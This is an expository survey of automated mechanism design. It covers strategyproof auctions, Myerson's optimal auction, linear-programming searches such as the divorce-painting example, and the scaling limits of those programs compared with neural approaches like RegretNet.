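# Automated mechanism design: searching classes of strategyproof mechanisms with data

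## Strategyproof mechanisms, participation and the design problem

Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules for people who hold private information and pursue their own ends. An auction is the standard case. The seller does not know what each bidder would be willing to pay, so she has to ask, and the bidders' answers depend on how she will use them. A voting committee faces the same difficulty, as does a town deciding where to put a library. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates the field's beginnings to papers that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published from 1960 on, and most of its founding theorems to between 1961 and 1981.

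For a long time theorists did this work by hand, either guessing a rule and proving that it had good properties or stating the problem mathematically and solving it. This produced a few famous mechanisms, but Conitzer's chapter *Automated Mechanism Design* describes their limits. The most widely applicable ones maximise only the participants' total welfare, while those that maximise a seller's revenue cover narrow settings such as the sale of a single item. Automated mechanism design, which Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2002, replaces the derivation with computation. The designer describes one particular setting, including what she knows about the participants' likely preferences, and a program searches for rules that do well there. Much of this work searches a mechanism class, meaning a family of mechanisms indexed by parameters, for the member with the best average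 performance. The search has to preserve the guarantees that nobody gains by lying and nobody loses by taking part.

### Types, payments and the two guarantees

There are $n$ participants, called bidders here because most of the examples are auctions. Bidder $i$ has a type $v_i$, which is its private information, usually the values it places on the possible outcomes. When one item is for sale, the type is a single number. The other bidders' types are written $v_{-i}$. A mechanism collects a report from each bidder and maps the reports $v$ to an outcome $a(v)$ and a payment $p_i(v)$ from each bidder. A bidder's utility is its value for the outcome minus its payment, $v_i(a(v)) - p_i(v)$. This formula assumes that bidders are risk-neutral and do not care what the others pay. Conitzer counts these assumptions among the restrictions of the classical mechanisms.

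A mechanism is strategyproof if truthful reporting is best for each bidder whatever the others report. For every bidder $i$, every true type $v_i$, every possible lie $v_i'$ and all reports $v_{-i}$ of the others,

$$v_i\big(a(v_i, v_{-i})\big) - p_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i\big(a(v_i', v_{-i})\big) - p_i(v_i', v_{-i}).$$

This property is also called dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC). Both sides of the inequality use the true type $v_i$ to value the outcome, because a lie changes what the bidder gets and pays but not what it wants.

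The guarantee about participation is individual rationality. A bidder who stays out gets nothing and pays nothing, so a truthful bidder must never fall below zero:

$$v_i\big(a(v_i, v_{-i})\big) - p_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } i,\ v_i \text{ and } v_{-i}.$$

Both conditions have weaker versions that hold only on average. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if the truthfulness inequality holds in expectation over $v_{-i}$, given that the others report truthfully. Participation can likewise hold "ex interim", which means on average over the others' types. The participation inequality above is "ex post", which means it holds in every case.

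*Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) gives an example that shows how much the difference can matter. Two bidders each value an item at 10 or 100. Their values are correlated, and each bidder believes with probability 2/3 that the other's value is the same as its own. The seller charges 100 for the item if either bidder reports 100, and 10 otherwise. She also requires anyone who reports 10 to accept a side bet, which costs that bidder 30 if the other reports 100 and pays it 15 if the other reports 10. An honest low bidder breaks even on this bet, since $\tfrac23 \cdot 15 - \tfrac13 \cdot 30 = 0$. A high bidder who pretends to be low expects to lose 15 on the bet, which cancels the 15 it could expect to gain by buying the item at 10. Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium, and the seller collects 70 on average, the whole value of the item.

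The auction is Bayesian incentive compatible and individually rational on average, but it is unlikely that anyone would run it. A low bidder who meets a high one pays 30 and receives nothing, and a high bidder who learns that its rival will report 10 gains 60 by lying. Incentive compatibility and individual rationality both depend on the bidders having exactly the beliefs that the seller ascribes to them.

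Under a strategyproof mechanism, a bidder need not know anything about its rivals. Strategyproofness can reduce revenue, by an amount that depends on the setting. Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, point out that strategyproofness and the averaged condition coincide when there is only one buyer. The two conditions allow the same optimal revenue when a type is a single number, but with several items strategyproofness can leave the seller with less.

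### Why truthful mechanisms are enough

The revelation principle, which several researchers arrived at between 1973 and 1979, shows that a designer can consider only mechanisms in which bidders report their types and the truthfulness inequality holds, without losing any equilibrium outcome. This is true even though real auctions have rounds, clocks and opening bids, and bidders in them plan and bluff. Suppose an auction game has an equilibrium, in which each type of each bidder follows some strategy. The designer can build a new mechanism that takes each bidder's reported type, works out the strategy that type would have followed in the old game, and carries out the result. If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as before. Honesty is an equilibrium because a bidder who could gain by lying to the new mechanism could, as Myerson puts it, have gained by "lying to himself" in the old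 one.

Novikov stresses that the principle guarantees a truthful equilibrium but does not rule out others. Myerson's side-bet auction has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always claim the low value. The seller then gives the item away and pays out 20 each time. A strategyproof mechanism is safer here as well, because reporting truthfully is a best reply to anything the others do.

### The second-price auction and the VCG mechanism

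In the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value the item at 10, 7 and 4 and bid those amounts. The first bidder wins and pays 7. Its bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays. If it bid 20, it would still pay 7, and if it bid 6, it would miss the chance to buy an item worth 10 to it for 7. The second bidder could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for an item worth 7 to it. No bidder can gain by lying about its value, and a bidder that bids its true value never makes a loss.

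The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG mechanism, extends the idea to any set of outcomes. It picks the outcome $a^*$ of greatest total reported value and charges each bidder the loss that its presence causes the others:

$$p_i = \max_{a} \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a) \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a^*).$$

Suppose two items, A and B, are for sale. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and values it at 10. Bidder 2 wants only A and values it at 7, and bidder 3 wants only B and values it at 6. The best outcome gives A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3, for a total value of 13. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would get the pair, and the total value to the other bidders would be 10. With bidder 2 present, that total is 6, so bidder 2 pays $10 - 6 = 4$. Similarly, bidder 3 pays $10 - 7 = 3$.

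The mechanism is strategyproof because a bidder's utility after this payment equals the total value of the chosen outcome minus a quantity the bidder cannot affect. The bidder therefore does best under the outcome with the greatest true total value, and an honest report leads the mechanism to choose it.

The example also shows a weakness of VCG. The seller collects $4 + 3 = 7$, although bidder 1 was willing to pay up to 10 for the pair. VCG maximises welfare and sets payments to keep bidders honest, not to raise revenue.

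### The design problem

A designer with another goal has to look elsewhere. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a mechanism class, let $F$ be the distribution from which the types come, and let $L$ score the result. The design problem is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{v \sim F}\big[L(a_\theta, p_\theta, v)\big],$$

subject to the truthfulness and participation inequalities. For revenue, $L$ is the sum of the payments; for welfare, the sum of the bidders' values or of their utilities. Conitzer also allows for a designer who wants the worst-off participant to do as well as possible, and for a seller who takes an interest in who receives the item as well as in the money.

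This problem differs from ordinary optimisation under uncertainty because the reports depend on the mechanism. Suppose a seller has run second-price auctions for years with two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Bidders bid their values, so the price, which is the lower bid, averages 1/3, and the higher bid averages 2/3. If bids stayed the same, she could double her revenue by making winners pay their own bids. But under that rule, each bidder bids half their value in equilibrium, and the average price is again 1/3. Myerson proved the general version of this for independent values: expected revenue depends only on who gets the item in each case and the utility of each bidder's lowest type.

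Changing the rule therefore changes the data it receives. If every candidate rule is strategyproof, this problem goes away, because reports equal types under all of them and a sample of types from the population can be used to score any candidate. Otherwise, the designer needs a theory of how people bid. Roughgarden (2016), in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, describes a 2008 field experiment at Yahoo in which the economists Ostrovsky and Schwarz set new reserve prices, the lowest prices at which the seller will sell, for roughly half a million search keywords. Yahoo's advertising auction was not truthful, so they could not treat bids as values and had to infer the values by assuming that advertisers were playing one particular equilibrium. The new prices raised revenue by several percent, so the assumption was good enough for the purpose, but it added a possible source of error.

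### Myerson's optimal auction for one item

For a single item and independent values, Myerson solved the design problem completely. His answer is the yardstick for much of what came later.

Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, give a short route to the central formula. In a strategyproof auction without lotteries, each bidder in effect faces a take-it-or-leave-it price $o$ that depends only on the others' reports. Let the bidder's value lie between 0 and 1, let $F(v)$ be the probability that it is at most $v$, and let $f$ be the density. The bidder accepts with probability $1 - F(o)$, so the expected revenue from it is $o(1 - F(o))$. The derivative of this with respect to $o$ is

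$$1 - F(o) - o f(o) = -\left(o - \frac{1 - F(o)}{f(o)}\right) f(o).$$

Revenue at a price of 1 is zero, so integrating from $o$ up to 1 gives

$$o\,(1 - F(o)) = \int_o^1 \varphi(x) f(x)\,dx, \qquad \varphi(v) = v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)}.$$

The function $\varphi$ is the virtual value, and the right-hand side is its total over exactly those types that buy. Summing over all bidders shows that the auction's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner, counted as zero when the item stays unsold. Myerson's own proof also covers lotteries and Bayesian incentive compatible auctions.

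The fraction in $\varphi$ measures the revenue lost by keeping the bidder truthful. To sell to type $v$ as well, the seller must lower her price a little, and then every type above $v$ pays less too. Bulow and Roberts showed in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* (1989) that the seller's problem is the same as that of a monopolist who charges different prices in different markets. The virtual value corresponds to marginal revenue, which is what the monopolist earns from one more sale after deducting the price cut on all the others.

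The optimal rule gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or leaves it with the seller if all virtual values are negative. The rule is strategyproof only if a winner who raises its bid still wins. This condition holds if $\varphi$ increases with $v$, in which case the distribution is called regular. For other distributions, Myerson replaced $\varphi$ with a flattened version that never decreases. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

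For values uniform on $[0,1]$, $F(v) = v$ and $f(v) = 1$, so $\varphi(v) = 2v - 1$, which is zero at $v = 1/2$. A seller facing one bidder should post a price of 1/2, which sells half the time and earns 1/4 on average. With two bidders, the higher value also has the higher virtual value, so the optimal auction is the second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2.

The gain is easy to compute for any reserve $r$. With probability $2r(1-r)$ exactly one bidder is above the reserve and pays $r$. With probability $(1-r)^2$ both are, and the price is the lower of the two values, on average $r + (1-r)/3$. In total the revenue is

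$$R(r) = 2r^2(1-r) + (1-r)^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{3}\right) = \frac{1 + 3r^2 - 4r^3}{3}.$$

With no reserve, expected revenue is $R(0) = 1/3$. The derivative, $2r - 4r^2$, is zero at $r = 1/2$, where $R(1/2) = 5/12$. The extra 1/12 comes from avoiding sales when both values are below 1/2. The winner's virtual value is negative in those sales, and without a reserve they contribute exactly $-1/12$ to the seller's expected revenue. With the reserve at 1/2, however, the item goes unsold a quarter of the time, although both bidders want it and the seller has no use for it.

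When bidders' values follow different distributions, the optimal auction may not sell to the highest bidder. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform on $[0, 100]$ and the other's is uniform on $[0, 200]$. Their virtual values are $2v_1 - 100$ and $2v_2 - 200$. At values of 80 and 120, the virtual values are 60 and 40, so the first bidder wins and pays 70. This handicap keeps the second bidder, who probably has a high value, from winning with a low bid.

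Myerson noted that his auction remains truthful and individually rational even if the seller has the densities wrong, so a bad estimate of $F$ costs her only revenue. The gain from the right reserve is also limited. Roughgarden cites Bulow and Klemperer's theorem that, for regular distributions, a plain second-price auction with one extra bidder earns at least as much expected revenue as the optimal auction without that bidder. In the uniform example, adding a third bidder raises the plain auction's expected revenue to 1/2, compared with 5/12 for the optimal auction with two bidders.

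All of this assumes that a bidder's type is a single number. With several items, a bidder can misreport in many directions at once, and the argument from one take-it-or-leave-it price no longer applies. Curry, Fan and colleagues remark in their 2025 survey, *Automated Mechanism Design*, that almost no analytical results were known about optimal strategyproof auctions of several items to several bidders. The optimum is still unknown for two additive bidders and two items with values uniform on $[0,1]$. This gap is the main reason revenue became the model problem for automated search.

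### Three ways to keep a searched mechanism strategyproof

The most direct method is to give a solver the inequalities as constraints. If each bidder has finitely many types, every inequality is linear in the unknown probabilities and payments, and a linear program finds the true optimum. Conitzer and Sandholm began this way. But the linear program grows quickly. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) count $k^{nm}$ combinations of types for $n$ bidders and $m$ items when each bidder has $k$ possible values for each item. Two bidders, two items and ten values make 10,000 combinations and nearly two million truthfulness constraints. The guarantee also covers only the listed types. If real values lie between them, as Curry and colleagues note, rounding a bid to the nearest listed type creates opportunities for bidders to gain by lying.

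A designer can instead choose a class of mechanisms that are truthful for every setting of their parameters. For example, the second-price auction with reserve $r$ is strategyproof for every $r$, so the seller can search over $r$ without constraints. A menu is also strategyproof for a single buyer. The seller posts a list of outcomes with prices, and the buyer receives the entry it likes best, so it has no reason to misstate its values whatever the prices are. Including the option to receive nothing and pay nothing ensures that the buyer is willing to participate. The drawback of restricting the search to such a class is that it may not contain the best mechanism. Myerson's theorem guarantees that it does for reserve prices and a regular distribution, but no such guarantee is known in most other settings.

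The remaining approach lets the search range over rules that bidders could manipulate, and penalises the manipulation. The penalty uses regret, the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting:

$$\text{regret}_i(v) = \max_{v_i'} \Big[ v_i\big(a(v_i', v_{-i})\big) - p_i(v_i', v_{-i}) \Big] - \Big[ v_i\big(a(v)\big) - p_i(v) \Big].$$

Regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting, is zero everywhere in a strategyproof mechanism. RegretNet, a neural network for auctions developed by Dütting and colleagues, maximises revenue minus a penalty for regret, which drives average regret close to zero. Curry and colleagues warn that large violations can still survive for a tiny share of types and escape measurement. Assuming honest bids can also overstate revenue. In the uniform example, an auction that charges each winner its full bid would appear to earn 2/3 under this assumption, far above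 the 5/12 that any truthful auction can reach. Trained networks can show a milder form of this error. Jiang and colleagues found cases in which RegretNet's reported revenue exceeded a proven upper limit on what strategyproof auctions can earn.

Penalised search therefore needs a step that verifies the learned rule or repairs it. Guo and colleagues do both for single-item auctions. They keep the network small enough for an exact solver to check all possible bids for cases where a winner would lose by bidding more. If the solver finds such a case and further training does not remove it, another program raises the price offered to the winner until it is removed. This restores the exact guarantee, but the method is limited to tiny networks.

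### What it means to recover a known optimum

Researchers usually test a search method first on a problem whose answer is known, and reports of success can mean quite different things.

A match in revenue is the weakest evidence that a search has found the optimal rule, because revenue changes little near its maximum. In the uniform example, a reserve of 0.45 is ten percent too low but earns about 0.414, less than one percent below the optimal 0.417. A stronger result is to match the rule itself, with the same allocation and prices for every type. A theorist can read and generalise such a rule, and in a setting without a known answer it can serve as a conjecture.

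Neither kind of match proves that nothing better exists. A proof needs an upper bound that holds for every admissible mechanism and that the candidate attains. For one item, virtual values provide this bound. No auction can earn more than the expected highest virtual value, counted as zero when negative. For two uniform bidders the bound is 5/12, and the auction with a reserve of 1/2 earns exactly that. With several items, such bounds are much harder to construct. Curry and colleagues report that researchers have proved some learned mechanisms optimal, but had to work out each bound by hand.

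An auction found by tuning parameters may be proved optimal only years later. In 2007 Jehiel and colleagues tuned a one-parameter family of auctions for two bidders and two items with values uniform on $[0,1]$. The best auction in the family favours selling both items to the same bidder, by a margin of 1/3, and earns 637/810, or about 0.786. A seller who may keep the items can earn more, because two separate second-price auctions, each with a reserve of 1/2, earn $2 \cdot 5/12$, or about 0.833. It remained open whether any other strategyproof auction that always sells both items could earn more than 637/810. In *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (November 2026), Okada and Mikami proved that none can, even with lotteries.

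## Linear programs over small sets of types

Before Conitzer and Sandholm founded the field with *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), a few researchers had used computers to adjust auction rules. Conitzer's chapter mentions work by Cliff, Byde and Phelps, who tuned a parameter of an auction and scored each setting with simulated bidders that evolved together with the auction. Their method did not require truthful bidding, whereas Conitzer and Sandholm searched the space of all mechanisms with truthfulness as a constraint.

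One advantage of designing a mechanism for a single setting is that impossibility theorems may not apply. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, for example, says that under any voting rule with at least three possible outcomes, some voter will sometimes gain by lying, unless one voter dictates the result. But the theorem assumes that voters could have any preferences. If a committee can rule out many of those preferences, a good strategyproof rule may exist, and a program can look for it.

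### The program

Suppose each of the $n$ participants has a finite list of possible types, and there is a finite list of outcomes $o$. The designer knows the probability $\Pr(v)$ of each type profile $v$, which specifies one type for each participant. A mechanism is then a table with one row per profile. The row contains the probability $x(v,o)$ of choosing each outcome and the payment $p_i(v)$ from each participant, and these numbers are the unknowns. A seller who wants revenue solves

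$$\max_{x,\,p}\ \sum_{v} \Pr(v) \sum_i p_i(v)$$

subject to the following constraints for every participant $i$, every profile $v$ and every lie $v_i'$:

$$\sum_o v_i(o)\,x(v,o) - p_i(v) \;\ge\; \sum_o v_i(o)\,x\big((v_i',v_{-i}),o\big) - p_i(v_i',v_{-i}),$$

$$\sum_o v_i(o)\,x(v,o) - p_i(v) \;\ge\; 0, \qquad \sum_o x(v,o) = 1, \qquad x(v,o) \ge 0.$$

The first line is the strategyproofness constraint, and the second begins with individual rationality. Since the list of types fixes the values $v_i(o)$, every expression is linear in the unknowns. A designer who cares about welfare puts the participants' expected values into the objective and can subtract their payments as a loss. If money is unavailable, she removes the payments. For Bayesian incentive compatibility, she replaces the strategyproofness constraints with their averages over the other participants' types.

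Both guarantees average over the mechanism's own lottery, so a participant who is content with the odds can still be unhappy with the draw.

If each of $n$ participants has $T$ types, there are $T^n$ profiles and about $nT^{n+1}$ truthfulness constraints. Both numbers grow exponentially with $n$, but for a fixed $n$ they grow as a power of $T$, and a computer can solve the program in polynomial time.

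### Why lotteries make the problem easier

Conitzer (2026) notes in *Open problem* that in many real applications, people would not accept a mechanism that picks the outcome at random. To rule out lotteries, the designer can require every $x(v,o)$ to be 0 or 1, but this turns the linear program into a mixed integer program and makes the problem much harder. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best deterministic mechanism without payments is NP-complete, even with two participants and a designer who only wants to maximise their total welfare. The result holds for both strategyproof and Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms. NP-complete problems have no known algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

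A proof in Conitzer's chapter shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with the independent-set problem, which asks for a large set of points in a network with no two linked. Each point becomes a possible type of a single participant, and each type has a target, the outcome the designer would like to choose for it. A type values its own target at 0 and the target of any linked type at 1. If the designer gives two linked types their own targets, each would rather have the other's. Payments cannot fix this, because if one type pays at least as much as the other, it gains by claiming to be the other. The designer can therefore give targets only to types with no links among them, and gives the rest a harmless outcome that leaves them no reason to lie. So finding the best mechanism amounts to finding the largest independent set.

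With a single participant, strategyproofness and Bayesian incentive compatibility are equivalent, and so are the two versions of individual rationality, so one hardness proof covers all the combinations. Maximising revenue without lotteries is hard even with one participant. The main exception to this hardness is maximising the participants' total value when the designer does not care what they pay, because she can use the VCG mechanism. Conitzer lists an intermediate problem as open, which is to find the best deterministic strategyproof mechanism when the payments must sum to zero.

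Allowing lotteries removes the difficulty, because $x(v,o)$ can then take any value between 0 and 1 and the linear program applies. Lotteries can also improve the outcome. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example with two participants and three outcomes. The first participant is equally likely to be a mild type, which values the outcomes at 1, 2 and 0, or a keen type, which values them at 8, 2 and 0. The second participant has one type, which values the third outcome at 4 and the others at 0.

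The designer would like to choose the first outcome for the keen type and the third for the mild type, but the mild type would then gain 1 by claiming to be keen. The best deterministic mechanism gives the mild type the second outcome, for an expected welfare of $(2 + 8)/2 = 5$. A lottery can instead give the mild type the second or third outcome with equal probability. The mild type then expects 1 whether or not it lies, so it has no reason to lie, and expected welfare rises to $(3 + 8)/2 = 5.5$. Welfare is higher because the lottery uses the second outcome only as often as needed to remove the incentive to lie.

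The complexity results imply that lotteries sometimes help, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm. If lotteries never helped, solving the easy linear program would also solve the hard problem of computing how well a deterministic mechanism can do.

### The divorce settlement

The first published experiments, in Conitzer and Sandholm's *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design* (2003), ran these programs on CPLEX, a commercial solver. In the best-known example, a divorcing couple owns a painting, and an arbitrator can give it to the husband, give it to the wife, put it in a museum under their joint ownership, or burn it. Each spouse's attachment to the painting is independently low with probability 0.8 and high with probability 0.2. Their utilities are as follows:

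| Type | Gets the painting | Joint ownership | Other spouse gets it | Painting burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| High | 100 | 50 | 0 | −10 |

If the arbitrator knew the types, she would give the painting to whoever cared more. The couple's expected total utility would then be $0.64 \cdot 2 + 0.36 \cdot 100 = 37.28$.

Suppose first that she wants a strategyproof mechanism and can use neither payments nor lotteries. The solver returns a mechanism that gives the husband the painting whatever anyone reports, for an expected total of 21.6. The outcome has to be constant because both types rank the four outcomes in the same order. If the husband's report could change the outcome, he would make the report that led to the outcome he preferred, whatever his type, and the same is true of the wife. Permanent joint ownership would be fairer and would also yield 21.6, but the objective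 did not include fairness.

The second mechanism is only Bayesian incentive compatible, and it burns the painting when both spouses report high. If both report low, they share it, and otherwise it goes to the spouse who reports high. A low type who tells the truth expects $0.8 \cdot 1 = 0.8$. A low type who claims to be high gets the painting when the other spouse is low, but it burns when the other is high, for an expected $0.8 \cdot 2 - 0.2 \cdot 10 = -0.4$. The threat of burning therefore deters low types from lying. The painting rarely burns, since both spouses are high only 4 percent of the time, and the couple's expected total rises to 32.48.

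With lotteries, the arbitrator can burn the painting less often. Let $r$ be the probability of burning it when both spouses report high. If both spouses are low and tell the truth, one of them gets the painting, so the two low types' expected utilities from honesty add up to $0.8 \cdot 2 = 1.6$. Their expected utilities from lying add up to $3.2 + 0.4(1-r) - 4r$. Honesty requires the first sum to be at least as large as the second, so $r$ must be at least $5/11$, or about 0.45. The solver's solution uses this minimum. When both spouses report high, the husband gets the painting with the remaining probability, about 0.55. When both are low, he gets it with probability 0.57 and his wife with probability 0.43. The expected total is 35.10.

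With payments, the arbitrator no longer needs to burn the painting. Suppose the arbitrator still wants the couple to be as well off as possible and counts any money they pay as a loss. The solver's strategyproof mechanism gives the painting to the wife for a price of 2 if she reports high, and to the husband for free if she reports low. The painting always goes to a spouse who values it most. A low-type wife gains nothing by paying 2 for something worth 2 to her, and the husband's report has no effect. The expected total is 36.88, which is 0.4 below the ideal.

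Conitzer's lecture slides give two comparisons, converted here to the same scale. The best Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism with payments also reaches 36.88, so the stronger guarantee does not lower the best achievable value when payments are allowed. The VCG mechanism leaves the couple with only 31.36, less than they get from the mechanism that burns the painting, because VCG charges them 100 in total when both are high.

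Finally, the arbitrator may want to maximise her own income. She now needs a participation constraint, since otherwise she could demand unlimited sums. The solver's strategyproof mechanism sells the painting for 100 to a spouse who reports high. If both report low, it burns the painting, and she has to pay each spouse 10 in compensation. Burning it stops a high type from pretending to be low to get a bargain. Her expected income is $0.36 \cdot 100 - 0.64 \cdot 20 = 23.2$. If she instead let the husband have the painting for 2 whenever his wife reported low, she would expect only 21.6.

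| Objective and conditions | Both low | Only husband high | Only wife high | Both high | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, strategyproof, no payments or lotteries | Husband | Husband | Husband | Husband | 21.6 |
| Welfare, Bayesian, no payments or lotteries | Joint | Husband | Wife | Burn | 32.48 |
| Welfare, Bayesian, lotteries | Husband 0.57, wife 0.43 | Husband | Wife | Burn 0.45, husband 0.55 | 35.10 |
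| Welfare less payments, strategyproof | Husband | Husband | Wife pays 2 | Wife pays 2 | 36.88 |
| Arbitrator's income, strategyproof | Burn, each receives 10 | Husband pays 100 | Wife pays 100 | Wife pays 100 | 23.2 |

### Reinventing Myerson's auction

The same software was also run on a problem with a known answer, the sale of one item to two bidders whose values were independent and equally likely to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The program maximised revenue subject to Bayesian incentive compatibility and participation on average, with lotteries allowed.

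The solver's mechanism used no lotteries. The seller kept the item if both bids were below 0.5 and otherwise sold it to the higher bidder, with ties always going to the same person. This is the allocation rule of Myerson's optimal auction for values uniform on $[0,1]$, which has a reserve price of 1/2. The payments differed slightly from Myerson's because the constraints fixed only each type's average payment, and CPLEX distributed the payments differently across type profiles.

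The solver recovered the rule itself, and because it solves linear programs exactly, the result is optimal for these five values. But Conitzer's chapter points out that the solver handled one instance and did not derive Myerson's general formula. The instance also doesn't single out a reserve of 0.5. With a single bidder, prices of 0.5 and 0.75 sell with probability 3/5 and 2/5, so both earn 0.3. With two bidders, the optimal auctions with these two reserves both earn 0.5, so the solver could just as well have returned the higher reserve. The problem also differs somewhat from the one where values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, in which the highest possible revenue is 5/12 rather than 0.5.

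### Several items and a self-interested seller

No optimal auction was known for selling several items. In one experiment, two bidders competed for two items, and each bidder valued each item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A bidder who valued both items at 2 also received a bonus of 2 for getting the pair, which was then worth 6. The best Bayesian incentive compatible auction earned 3.9375 on average, compared with 2.6875 for the VCG mechanism. Its only inefficiency came from keeping items that neither bidder valued highly, as Myerson's auction does with a reserve price.

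A larger example had three bidders with eight types each, which makes 512 profiles, and 16 ways to allocate the two items. The solver took 5.9 seconds to find an auction that earned 5.434. This auction used lotteries, but the best deterministic auction earned the same amount. In other auctions of several items, lotteries can increase the seller's revenue.

The solver produced a counterexample with a single buyer and two items, A and B. With probability 0.3 the buyer values only A, at 1, and with probability 0.3 it values only B, at 1. Otherwise it is flexible and values either item at 0.75, with no extra value for having both. The best mechanism charges 1 for the item to a buyer who wants only A or only B. A flexible buyer pays 0.75 and receives A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. A buyer who wants only A gains nothing by pretending to be flexible, because a 0.75 chance of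 getting A is worth exactly the 0.75 it would pay. The seller earns 0.9 in expectation, which is the buyer's full expected value for the items. A deterministic mechanism has to give the flexible buyer a specific item, and anyone who wants that item can then get it for 0.75, so expected revenue falls to 0.825.

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Self-interested Automated Mechanism Design and Implications for Optimal Combinatorial Auctions* (2004), studied such sellers in general, as designers who care about their income and perhaps about which outcome occurs, but not about the participants' welfare. The designer still has to ask for participants' preferences, because nobody will take part at a loss. As in the 2002 results, finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete, but the best mechanism with lotteries can be found by solving a linear program.

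Auctions of many items are harder still because the number of possible allocations grows exponentially with the number of items. Conitzer and Sandholm found a way around this when each bidder values a set of items only as much as the best item in it. The seller then never needs to give anyone more than one item, since taking away the others does not hurt an honest bidder and makes lying less attractive. With $k$ bidders and $m$ items, at most $(m+1)^k$ allocations remain. For a fixed number of bidders, a program can list these allocations and find the best auction with lotteries in polynomial time.

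### Getting around an impossibility theorem

In general, no mechanism can guarantee truthful reports, voluntary participation, a balanced budget and the right decision every time, even if truthfulness has to hold only on average. A public-goods experiment tested whether a mechanism designed for one specific setting could do so. Two people are deciding whether to build a bridge that costs 6, and their payments have to cover the cost. The first values it at 1 with probability 0.4 and at 10 otherwise. The second values it at 2 with probability 0.6 and at 11 otherwise. The bridge is worth building unless both values are low.

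For these numbers, the solver found a Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism that does all of this. It also satisfies the stronger participation constraint, under which nobody loses in any profile. No strategyproof mechanism can do the same. Suppose a strategyproof mechanism always builds the bridge when it should. If the second person reports a high value, the first can claim a low value and pay at most 1. If the first reports a high value, the second can claim a low one and pay at most 2. So when both values are high, they would contribute at most 3 towards the cost of 6.

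The best strategyproof mechanism gives up some efficiency instead. When only the second person reports a high value, it builds the bridge with probability 2/3. This reduces what the first person can gain by understating a high value. The solver again uses a lottery where a definite decision would give someone a reason to misreport.

### Objections to computed mechanisms

A solver returns a table, which can be hard to understand. The rule for the auction with three bidders has 512 entries. Sandholm (2003), in *Automated Mechanism Design*, argued that participants do not need to understand the table, only that taking part and telling the truth is best for them. This is a fair answer for bidders who trust whoever makes the claim. It is less helpful to a theorist who hopes to extract a general principle. The Myerson experiment shows this difficulty, since people recognised the reserve price because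 they already knew what to look for.

Another objection is that the designer needs to know the probabilities of the types. Sandholm argued that a large company often knows a lot about its suppliers and would be silly to ignore that knowledge. Myerson's auction also depends on the distribution, so the requirement comes from maximising revenue and isn't specific to the linear program.

### Why the method does not scale

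In early tests, running times rose quickly with the number of participants. Conitzer's chapter reports that, on random welfare problems with four outcomes and four types per participant, the solver needed 1.3 seconds to find the best strategyproof mechanism with lotteries for four participants, and 48 seconds for five. Without lotteries, the times were 8 seconds and almost 12 minutes. When the aim was to maximise revenue from four participants without lotteries, the solver had not found the best strategyproof mechanism after six hours. Conitzer argued that small problems can matter too, since an auction of two Picassos may bring in as much as an auction of a million plane tickets.

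Faster computers have not much increased the size of the problems these linear programs can handle. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, tried the linear program on two additive bidders and three items, with every value independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. They allowed only five levels for each of the six values, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ profiles. Because the bidders are additive, each profile needs only six probabilities, one for each bidder and item, and two payments, instead of a probability for every possible allocation. The program therefore has 125,000 variables.

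There are far more constraints. Each bidder has $5^3 = 125$ types and therefore 124 possible lies in every profile. With the participation constraints, this makes $15{,}625 \cdot 250$, or about 3.9 million constraints. A commercial solver took 69 hours. Six levels would give 20 million constraints and seven would give 81 million. Dütting and colleagues could not solve any grid finer than five levels within a week. Jiang and colleagues work with finer grids through the dual of this program, which bounds revenue from above.

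The 69-hour computation did not produce a usable auction. Real values lie between the grid points, so Dütting and colleagues rounded each bid to the nearest listed type and applied the solver's table. Rounding broke both guarantees. Average regret was 0.019, and honest bidders fell below zero utility by an average of 0.027. The auction appeared to earn 1.53. Their neural network, RegretNet, earned 1.291 with regret below 0.001 and no participation violations, after about nine hours of training.

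A seller could not collect 1.53, as a case with one item and one buyer shows. Let the buyer's value be uniform on $[0,1]$, and suppose the seller rounds it to the nearest of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The best price for the rounded values is 0.5. Any value above 0.375 rounds to at least 0.5, so the seller appears to sell with probability 0.625 and earn 0.3125. But no truthful mechanism that the buyer would willingly join can earn more than 0.25. The excess comes from buyers with values between 0.375 and 0.5, who pay more than the item is worth to them. If they stay out or report a lower value, revenue falls to 0.25.

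In this example, these buyers' losses average only about 0.008 over all types, and so does the regret. Yet the seller has overstated her revenue by 0.0625, eight times as much, because a buyer who would lose a few cents on a purchase cancels the whole purchase. So even with violations of only 0.019 and 0.027, the revenue of 1.53 could be off by much more. For comparison, three separate Myerson auctions, which are truthful for all values, would earn $3 \cdot 5/12 = 1.25$.

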